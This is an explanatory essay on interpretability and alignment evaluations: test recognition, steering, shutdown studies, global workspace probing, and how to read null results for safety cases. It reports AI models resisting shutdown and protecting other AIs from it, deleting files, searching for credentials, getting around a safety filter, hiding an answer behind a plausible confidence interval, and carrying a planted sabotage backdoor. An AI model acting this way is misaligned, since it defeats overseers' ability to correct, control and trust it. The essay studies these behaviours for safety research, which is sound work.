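Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests explains part of its improvement on certain tests, but not all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, supports this conclusion by noting that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation where an identical situation could easily come up in ordinary use, so it could not have known that it was being tested. This is more reassuring about everyday behaviour than about rare, high-stakes opportunities, which are the hardest situations to imitate convincingly. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, was more cautious. Fortune (2025) reported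 that Apollo could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the low rates of deception it saw.

The argument's first two premises hold for Sonnet 4.5, at least on some tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment is not evidence of deceptive alignment. When steered, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or with where a scenario was leading, rather than pursuing aims of its own. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that had changed in training, though Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight". These numbers could have come from either a model that expects good behaviour to protect a goal or one that is merely reminded of its principles.

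### Side effects of steering

In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that for a short time it could delete the files without leaving a record. The model refuses to delete anything when it isn't steered, and it doesn't mention a test. When it is steered away from the "testing" direction, it does its routine work and then deletes the files.

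Anthropic takes this as a hint that silent recognition contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing it, which is unusual when models misbehave in these scenarios without steering. The researchers suggest that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may simply have made it reason worse. They chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not garble the text, but a model can lose some judgement well before its text becomes garbled.

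Worse reasoning doesn't explain every case. In another scenario, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the data policy, so it could still identify the rule.

Later work on a different model suggests another explanation. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on why earlier versions sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards paranoia had the opposite effect. Subtracting a feature for suspicious content from Sonnet 4.5 may have had a similar effect to steering it towards "relaxed". If so, the model misbehaved more because it deliberated less, regardless of what it represented about being in a test. This is speculative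 because it extends a result to a different model and a different kind of behaviour. One could test it by steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "relaxed" and checking whether misaligned actions rise by as much as they did when the feature was subtracted. Ten random features are unlikely to include one that works as well as a control.

The Mythos Preview experiments also show that the effect of steering doesn't always increase with its strength. Researchers steered the model on a transcript in which it had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Subtracting a feature for unsafe code made it do the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused and described the task as unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate push made the bad action more common and a stronger push led to refusals, so an experiment at only one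 strength could suggest either that steering encourages the action or that it prevents it.

### The Gemini model that resisted shutdown

Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a script that was about to interrupt its work on maths problems, and some people suspected a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's team looked for the cause in the model's written reasoning and the prompt, not in its activations.

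In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, how often the model complied with shutdown depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if its very next action triggered the shutdown. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied 7% of the time, though the other 93% includes fairly innocent behaviour, such as trying to submit its answers early. It complied 84% of the time when the prompt warned of a possible shutdown and told it to comply, and 100% of the time when the prompt also said that this instruction took priority over all others.

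The team tested this explanation with two more versions of the experiment. In one, they told the model it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which ought to provoke any survival drive. In the other, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, so it had no task left to finish. The model complied every time in both versions.

The team took its hypothesis from the model's written reasoning and tested it by changing the prompt. The conclusion that the conflict with the maths task mattered therefore doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning faithfully records what the model computed.

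A commenter objected that the team had explained the behaviour without making it less worrying. On this view, the model realises that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but does not think this justifies disobeying an explicit order. The same reasoning would apply to almost any task, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that would help complete one. A reply distinguished resisting shutdown to finish the current task from a general tendency to self-preservation that training might produce, and argued that the experiment gives no evidence of the general tendency. This seems right, because the model did not resist once its task was finished. But the commenter was worried about task-driven resistance, and the experiment supports that worry.

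Palisade Research, which built the original shutdown test, also got less clear-cut results. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not always end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found they worked less well than its own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

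The explanation may not apply to newer models in other situations. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials. One of the researchers said the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task.

Test recognition is also a problem for the shutdown study. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats the whole situation as a puzzle has no reason to believe it will be wiped, so perfect compliance under that threat is weak evidence of what it would do if it took the threat seriously. Google DeepMind accepts this. Rewording the prompt can't fully solve the problem, because the model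 may not believe the new wording either. A more direct approach would be to suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

### Silent recognition in later models

Anthropic withheld the full results of an older set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often identified these scenarios as tests, and probably recognised them even when it did not say so. Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Opus 4.6. Suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2*. Anthropic found much the same for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

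For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tried to measure how often the model recognised a test without saying so. It applied an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words, just before each reply. After discarding audits that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic found signs of recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In one case, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium on a made-up darknet market and wrote about nuclear proliferation as if the stakes were real. The verbaliser's output for that case described a safety evaluation.

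As a control, the researchers applied the method to 465 transcripts of employees using the model for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed silent recognition, so the verbaliser doesn't report tests everywhere. But programming sessions lack dramatic elements such as uranium dealers, and the verbaliser may report a test whenever the activations encode something that resembles one. Anthropic admits that the rate of false alarms could be higher in real high-stakes situations. A better control would use real conversations as dramatic as the audits, though a developer may have few of those.

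The researchers also built a contrast direction from prompts with and without a statement that the prompt was a test. This direction was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so either at least one of them often measured the property incorrectly or they measured different things. The 7.6% is therefore a rough estimate.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A month later, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet, based on its scores in an automated audit of behaviour. Test recognition could make these scores unreliable, so that assessment partly depends on whether its effects on behaviour are still modest.

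### Did the model know it was doing something wrong?

Anthropic ran other checks on Mythos Preview for a different argument, about whether an agent that breaks a rule represents its action as a violation. Developers can teach an agent to notice a rule it missed, but better information will not help much if the agent represents the action as a violation and goes ahead anyway. Behavior alone may not distinguish these cases, so Anthropic looked for features related to risk and rule-breaking at the moment of the action.

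It often found them. While the model searched a computer's memory for credentials, features for security risks and unsafe code were active, as were features for persisting after failure. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the recognition of risk.

A second case was harder to interpret. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model then planned a way around the filter. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text contained nothing about concealment, but the verbaliser's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. To reconcile the two, Anthropic suggests that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but it slightly weakens the whole approach, because an active "policy violation" feature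 would then not establish that the model represents its action as wrong.

In a third case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and chose a confidence interval that would not look suspicious. It stated this in its written reasoning, so nobody needed its activations to detect the cover-up. The activations did help explain the search. No worrying features were active when the model wrote it, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident.

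Anthropic also monitored a sample of the model's training runs for features linked to deception, cheating and similar concepts, and people reviewed the most worrying cases. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but it never used the features' activity as a training signal, which avoids the main danger Hubinger identified in training against an overseer's verdict.

### A structure predicted by a theory of the mind

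Most of these checks look for one concept at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested a claim about how a model organises its concepts. The claim comes from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read.

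If a language model has something similar, it should have a limited set of representations that it can put into words, keep active when told to, reason with and use for many different tasks, while most of its computation happens outside that set. Gurnee and colleagues selected representations only by whether the model could put them into words, then tested whether they also had the other properties.

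Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer's activations at that position or any later one, $t'$. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. $J_\ell$ is averaged over texts because the effect in a single text would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with the concept's role in that text.

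Asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers, but words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the list. The model also used representations of this kind for several purposes. Anthropic explains in a summary of the work that once "France" is present, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. With these representations suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

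This is good evidence for the division of labour that the theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues also found that these representations connect unusually widely with the model's weights. They had selected the representations for affecting later words across many texts, so wide connections to later layers are partly to be expected. The wide connections from earlier layers are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues note that parts of the theory, such as signals that loop back and forth between brain regions, have no clear counterpart in a transformer, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

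Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts the company invited to respond, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. The exchange probably improved the work, but it means their commentary is not an outside review. An independent explainer, *J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

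Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens in audits. In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared on the list when the model's output contained nothing so explicit. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared too, and removing their representations could make the model behave maliciously. This supports the Sonnet 4.5 result with a different method, although removing "fake" could also make a model less wary in general. The lens also found telling words in two models with planted flaws, such as "secretly" and "trick" in one that writes malicious code.

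The workspace could matter most for claims that something, such as scheming, is absent from a model. If elaborate scheming requires complex reasoning, and complex reasoning has to pass through a small set of representations that people can translate into words, then an auditor could search that set instead of the whole network. This would favour Millidge's guess that deception needs large-scale coordination over Steiner's worry about many small connections. But the argument depends on both premises, and Gurnee and colleagues say their lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely. The basic version of the lens misses any concept that takes more than one of the model's word fragments to write. A habit of misbehaving in response to some trigger also might not need the workspace.

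### When the written reasoning is harder to read

The shutdown study succeeded partly because Gemini wrote out its confusion in plain language, but developers can't count on models to do this. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning is denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier models, and that the model does not always write that it recognises a test. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it takes them.

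*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. Reading the reasoning is still a sensible first step, but "the model wrote nothing suspicious" is a poor premise for a safety argument if the reasoning is becoming harder to follow and the model leaves much of its recognition of tests unwritten.

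The same critique points out that the evaluators of Opus 4.8 came largely from its own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Some internal checks have the same problem. The verbaliser for Mythos Preview was an earlier version of Mythos Preview that researchers had trained to describe activations. The contrast direction is much cruder but doesn't rely on a second model's interpretation, and it agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

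## What a positive or a null result supports

Suppose a developer checks a model for a flaw, such as a hidden goal, and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the flaw was beforehand, how often the check detects it when it is there, and how often the check raises a false alarm when it isn't.

### From a result to a probability

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the flaw. The check flags 80% of the flawed models and 5% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

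| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80 | 20 |
| Not flawed | 45 | 855 |

Of the 125 flagged models, 80 have the flaw, so a positive result raises its probability from 10% to 64%. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 have the flaw, so a null result lowers its probability to 2.3%. In general, if the flaw has prior probability $p$, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, Bayes' rule gives

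$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The 80% detection rate would probably come from tests on planted flaws. If the check detects only 30% of naturally arising flaws, 70 flawed models pass, and a null result lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 70/925, or 7.6%. If flawed models hide their flaws so well that the check flags them no more often than clean models, a null result leaves the probability at 10%.

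The difference between 2.3% and 7.6% can change a decision. Suppose releasing a flawed model would do harm $H$, and holding a model back would cause a loss $D$. Holding it back is worthwhile if $P(\text{flaw}) \times H > D$. After a null result, $H$ must be more than about 44 times $D$ if the detection rate is 80%, but only about 13 times $D$ if it is 30%. A developer who thinks $H$ is 20 times $D$ should release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second.

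False alarms hardly affect what a null result implies. Even with no false alarms, a null result would leave a probability of 2.2%. They matter a lot for a positive result, which would imply a probability of only 31% if the false-alarm rate were 20%. The prior matters for both results. Someone who starts at 25%, Carlsmith's rough estimate for scheming, would still be at 6.6% after a null result from the 80% check, and at about 20% after one from the 30% check.

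A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two checks each catch 80% of flawed models and their misses are independent, only 4 of the 100 flawed models pass both, and a model with two null results has about a 0.5% chance of being flawed. If both checks rely on the same mistaken definition, they may miss the same 20 models, and the second null result adds almost no evidence.

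### When the check finds nothing

Take the assistant that might be trying to please its raters instead of helping people. Researchers train a probe to look for a prediction of what raters will think of an answer, and it finds none. The prediction may really be absent. There are also three less comforting explanations, which researchers can test:

- The instrument missed it. Researchers can ask the assistant to guess what a rater would think, so that it has to make the prediction, and see whether the probe responds. If not, the null result means little.
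- The definition was wrong. The assistant might please raters without predicting their reactions, because training taught it that long, confident answers score well. Researchers can look for answers that raters like but experts know are bad. If the assistant gives many of these while a working probe finds nothing, they were looking for the wrong thing.
- The test inputs did not call it up. Perhaps the assistant thinks about its raters only when it can't work out the right answer. Researchers can repeat the check on questions that are too hard for it.

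No single experiment shows that what an alignment argument predicts is absent. Absence becomes more likely as researchers rule out other explanations for a null result. A wrong definition of what they are looking for is probably the easiest explanation to overlook, because a better probe or a larger sample makes people more confident in the result without making it more relevant to the prediction.

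The trouble with test inputs is easier to quantify. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, the company distinguishes coherent misalignment, which is active during most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only in rare situations. As a rough measure, it suggests the share of possible inputs that set off computations people would consider misaligned if they could understand them perfectly. If that share is $q$, and researchers test $n$ inputs drawn at random, the chance that none of them sets off the flaw is

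$$(1-q)^n$$

A test of 10,000 inputs will almost certainly include some that trigger a flaw appearing on 1% of inputs. If the flaw appears on only one input in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the tested inputs will trigger it, so even a perfect instrument would usually find nothing. That flaw would still appear about ten times a day if people used the model a million times a day.

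An audit can miss a flaw that is present, as Anthropic found when it planted one. It trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after the model had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit, which had caught misaligned models in all its earlier exercises, did not detect this one, even though the developers had not trained the model to hide what it was doing. Monitoring of the model's actions did detect the bad behaviour, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after it has passed an audit.

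### When the check finds something

If the probe does respond, the assistant may be predicting its raters' reactions and using the prediction to choose its answers. But the probe could also be responding to a correlate, such as controversial topics, on which raters tend to have strong opinions. Or the assistant might represent what raters think because it has learned a lot about people, without this affecting its answers.

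Researchers can separate these explanations with two experiments. In the first, they keep the question the same but change the rater's description from someone who likes reassurance to someone who likes bluntness. In the second, they remove the direction the probe uses and see whether the assistant still adapts its answers to the rater.

| Explanation | Probe's output when only the rater changes | Answers after removing the direction |
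|---|---|---|
| The prediction is real and used | Changes | Adapt less to the rater |
| The probe detects a correlate | Stays about the same | No predictable change in how they adapt |
| The prediction is real but unused | Changes | Adapt as much or as little as before |

The last row is the least certain. If the answers adapt to the rater both before and after the removal, a second mechanism may be producing the same effect.

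A positive result can justify action before anyone knows which explanation is right. If the probability of the flaw is 64%, holding the model back is worthwhile when the harm it would cause is more than about 1.6 times the harm from waiting. But a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know the explanation, because training away a correlate would leave the flaw in place, and removing unused information wouldn't change the model's behavior.

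### From a premise to the conclusion

Even a perfectly reliable result settles only one premise of an argument that may have many. Suppose an argument for danger has five premises, and each has a 60% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The probability that all five are true is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. Confirming the first raises this to $0.6^4$, or about 13%, while refuting any of them lowers it to zero.

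Refuting a premise of the argument for deceptive alignment would not show that a model is safe, because models can become dangerous in other ways. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists deceptive alignment as one of five possible sources of misalignment. The others are:

- training that directly rewards a bad behaviour;
- training on one bad behaviour that leads to different ones;
- bad behaviour that the model learned from its original text data and that later training did not suppress;
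- training examples that each look harmless but together teach something bad.

None of these requires a model that plans to outlast its training. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 4% from deceptive alignment and 6% from everything else, with no overlap. Completely ruling out deceptive alignment would lower the risk to 6 in 96, or 6.25%, which is still more than half of the original.

If researchers found exploration hacking in the debate-trained agent, Buhl and colleagues' argument for safety would fail, but the agent might still be harmless. The developer would need another reason for confidence. If researchers confirmed that there was no exploration hacking, the developer would still have to defend the argument's other premises.

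### Dangers that nobody thought of

A targeted check can only test for dangers that somebody has described. Anthropic's risk reports have a similar limit, because they assess a list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that having an answer to eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the developers designed their defences without those eight in mind. Otherwise, the eight don't represent dangers the developers failed to anticipate. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice its models hacking real websites during evaluations until it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI.

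One remedy is to explore without a hypothesis, either by reading through a sparse autoencoder's features or by using anomaly detection, which flags inputs on which a model's computation is unusual. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests anomaly detection because people may not know in advance what a dangerous failure looks like. Ordinary activation monitoring requires researchers to specify the concepts beforehand, and a monitor trained on artificial examples may fail on the model's real behaviour. But unusual computation is often harmless, and anomaly detection could miss a flaw that is always active because it would not look unusual.

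Exploration also produces many false leads. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 features, one of which reflects a real danger, and the detection and false-alarm rates are again 80% and 5%. They should expect about 50 harmless features to look suspicious, so each suspicious feature would have less than a 2% chance of being the dangerous one. To find out whether a lead is real, researchers have to turn it into a hypothesis and test it on new data, which is a targeted check.

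A null result is harder to interpret after open-ended exploration than after a targeted check, because nobody can measure a detection rate for unknown dangers. Researchers can estimate it roughly by planting flaws without telling the explorers, but only for flaws that somebody could think of planting. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes several person-weeks of open-ended investigation by interpretability researchers. Anthropic thinks this investigation probably would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but probably not goals that were inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

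Exploration is the best way to find hypotheses that don't come from an argument. It may reveal a large, pervasive problem, but it can do little to rule out a rare one.

### A safety case built on features

In 2024 Anthropic sketched what a safety case based on interpretability might look like. The model in the sketch may be able to cause a catastrophe, and the developer can't rule out that the model can deceive its testers. All the evidence is hypothetical, and Anthropic chose optimistic results to show what a successful case would require.

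The developer trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. A weaker model, which the developer does not suspect of deception, labels the features. People then select the features of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The developer monitors these features whenever anyone uses the stronger model, and ends the session if one activates. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

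| Claim | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| The model can't sabotage the company or undermine oversight without setting off the monitor | In three model organisms, features of concern activate every time the model misbehaves and never in situations believed to be harmless. Switching them off prevents the misbehaviour |
| The monitor covers any concerning reasoning that happens often enough to cause a bad outcome | The autoencoders have seen enough data to learn the relevant features |
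| The model can't hide its abilities or motives during tests without getting caught | Researchers tell the model that it is in unmonitored use and steer it to believe this. It does not become more capable or misbehave |
| A null result in that experiment means the model isn't adapting to tests | The features used for steering track what the model treats as true, and changing them changes its behaviour as predicted |

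The experiments with model organisms address two of the problems with positive results. Switching the features off tests whether they cause the misbehaviour or merely accompany it, and the harmless situations give a false-alarm rate. The developer also tests the whole procedure against a red team, which knows the procedure but not the specific features and tries to produce a misaligned model that gets past it. The red team has to explain how the misalignment could plausibly arise in training, so it can't just edit the weights to make the model react to one particular input.

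The claim about coverage is the hardest to support, because it is a claim of absence. The developer has to show that no concerning reasoning takes place without activating a monitored feature. The sketch approaches this by counting examples. Researchers estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only in a specific context, and how many times an autoencoder must see something to learn a feature for it. If a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a feature takes 50, the autoencoder needs at least 5% of the model's original training data, and preferably more, because a random 5% would contain fewer than 50 of the examples about half the time. (These numbers are also invented.)

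This calculation assumes that natural flaws need at least as many examples as deliberate backdoors. This is plausible because someone planting a backdoor can choose very effective examples. But the count applies to the original training data, and a flaw could develop during later reinforcement learning. Even if a feature is learned, someone has to recognise that it is a concern. Anthropic acknowledges that whether a feature is harmful may depend on the circuit it is part of, in which case even a complete list of worrying features would not be enough.

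Anthropic gives several other reasons why the case might fail. A feature for harmful intent, like the toxic persona feature, would probably also respond to fictional villains, so ending every session where it activates could make the model useless for fiction. The features might change meaning over a long conversation. Steering might produce such strange activations that the model notices or behaves abnormally. It is also unclear what should count as winning the game if the red team succeeds once and the developer then improves the procedure. Anthropic thinks that none of its sketches, including this one, fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

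### What published risk reports rely on

Anthropic has since published risk reports on real models, and its conclusions do not rest mainly on interpretability. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) said that its safety policy did not yet depend on the report. In the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to assess the models definitively from them. It adds that neuroscientists, similarly, can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive. It therefore combines many kinds of evidence, including experience with similar earlier models, the incentives in training, behaviour in tests and real use, and limits on what the model can do without being noticed.

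Interpretability has a supporting role in that report. Besides the open-ended investigation, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations underlying its case with and without steering that suppressed the model's recognition of tests. The comparison supports the premise that the model's good behaviour was not just a reaction to being tested.

The sketch requires evidence that a null result from steering means the model isn't adapting to tests. But in the later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it has no direct evidence that its steering would reliably detect misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. It also did not use steering in its most realistic audits. Anthropic relies mainly on monitored use of the model inside the company to address test recognition, and uses the steering results as some additional evidence about more extreme situations. The sketch also assumes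 that the developer catches every planted flaw, but Anthropic's audit missed the model with the memory file.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving signs that its monitoring would detect. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence for this comes largely from evaluations, which a model with those abilities might recognise, though he finds some reassurance in results from natural language autoencoders. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its kinds of evidence are therefore less independent than they may look, and several null results could share one cause. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations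 from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

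## When a complete mechanistic account is worth its cost

Interpretability has only a supporting role in Anthropic's risk reports. Some researchers think people should aim to understand models well enough to judge them from their internals alone. Others would check only the premises of a particular argument, as Steiner proposed, or would pick problems that look useful and measure progress on them.

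### Starting from a task instead of an argument

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. The team now starts from a goal that would help people prepare for very capable AI, such as catching a model that schemes. It then picks a related task that it can measure on today's models, called a proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. Success on a good proxy task would convince the team that it had made progress towards the larger goal. The team still allows open-ended exploration, but it tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working.

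A proxy task is similar to a targeted check, and one experiment can be both. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, it was both testing a premise about why the model behaved well and repairing an evaluation that had stopped being informative. Researchers choose a targeted check because a conclusion about safety depends on the premise, but they can choose a proxy task because its result would be useful, without first writing out an argument.

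The two approaches also go wrong in different ways. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark of known lies by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. Someone who started from the argument for deceptive alignment would notice earlier that the argument doesn't require the model to lie. But that person might spend a year testing a premise of a bad argument, while a detector that catches some lies is useful even if every argument about deceptive alignment is wrong.

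One commenter on the announcement objected that choosing projects by their expected usefulness steers people away from important science, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he invented it. The team concedes this may be right and wants part of the field to do research without a predictable use, but it expects interpretability researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. Another commenter thought that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

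### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, responded to the announcement by arguing for complete understanding. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A programmer who opens a debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often discovers many wrong assumptions at once. Complete understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they can if a model is scheming.

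Gao also argues that understanding current systems will help with future ones. Those systems will probably look very different, and people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Finally, he argues that researchers can measure progress towards complete understanding even without a perfect definition of it. For example, they can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model performs worse.

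The argument about measurement is only partly reassuring. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. This leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but a technique can improve on a weak test without getting closer to passing a strong one. DeepMind's team found this with sparse autoencoders, where better reconstruction was little evidence of usefulness.

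Chris Olah made an earlier case, which Hubinger wrote up in 2019. Olah hoped that developers who could read a network would find problems before they used it, giving them a second chance to get it right. He also hoped that a field that understood its networks would design them more deliberately, with less trial and error. The first hope depends on the audit that Steiner thought would fail. The second doesn't require catching every bad process in a particular model, so Steiner's objection applies less to it.

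Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind doubt that complete understanding transfers better to future systems. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, and they point out that much interpretability research doesn't transfer well either. They would welcome a complex method that came from work toward complete understanding and verifiably worked on an important task, and they do not claim that such work is useless.

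### Even one answer may require the whole network

A commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean. If it means being able to answer any question about the system from what one already knows, nobody can achieve it, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person can remember. Perhaps it only means being able to answer any particular question after a lot of work. But a perfect answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network makes it wrong.

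Suppose researchers find the circuit that makes an assistant refuse to help with a crime, and show that it works on many requests. To conclude that the assistant will always refuse, they also have to rule out another circuit that overrides this one on an input they haven't tried, and that circuit could be anywhere in the network.

People could settle for answers that are very probably right. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but mentioned two discoveries that make it hard in practice. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove a component, so a component can matter even if removing it changes little. The other is negative heads, attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the network favours. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call the work ambitious if it only aims at probable answers, but wanted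 this research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

This reply is also a problem for targeted checks that something is absent. To confirm that the assistant *never* predicts its raters' reactions, researchers have to rule out hidden structure everywhere, just as they would for a perfect answer about refusals.

A complete account would at least help answer many questions. If supporting each claim that something is absent from the model took a fifth of the work of a complete account, and none of that work carried over to the next claim, a safety argument with more than five such claims would take less work to support with the complete account. This comparison only matters if someone can produce a complete account. Targeted checks let researchers choose the premise that is easiest to refute and stop once the remaining risk is low enough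 for the decision.

### What full explanations have cost so far

In 2022, researchers published a circuit for one narrow behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary". The circuit contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each (a channel carries a single number), for a total of more than 1,500 channels. It leaves out the layers that contain the model's ordinary neurons.

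In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks easier to explain by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

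One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

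Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of an "open bracket" detector over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If the detector outputs 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets in 20 words or symbols give an average of 0.1, but two in 100 give only 0.02. This explanation predicts that the model will make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. Predicting a surprising failure is much better evidence of understanding than only fitting known behaviour.

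Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Computing power is a bigger obstacle, since their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models with similar abilities. They conclude that the method can't fully explain frontier models or produce interpretable ones. They propose training a sparse model to match a large model's computations on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as ones that involve deception. In effect, this would make the method practical by turning it into something close to a targeted check.

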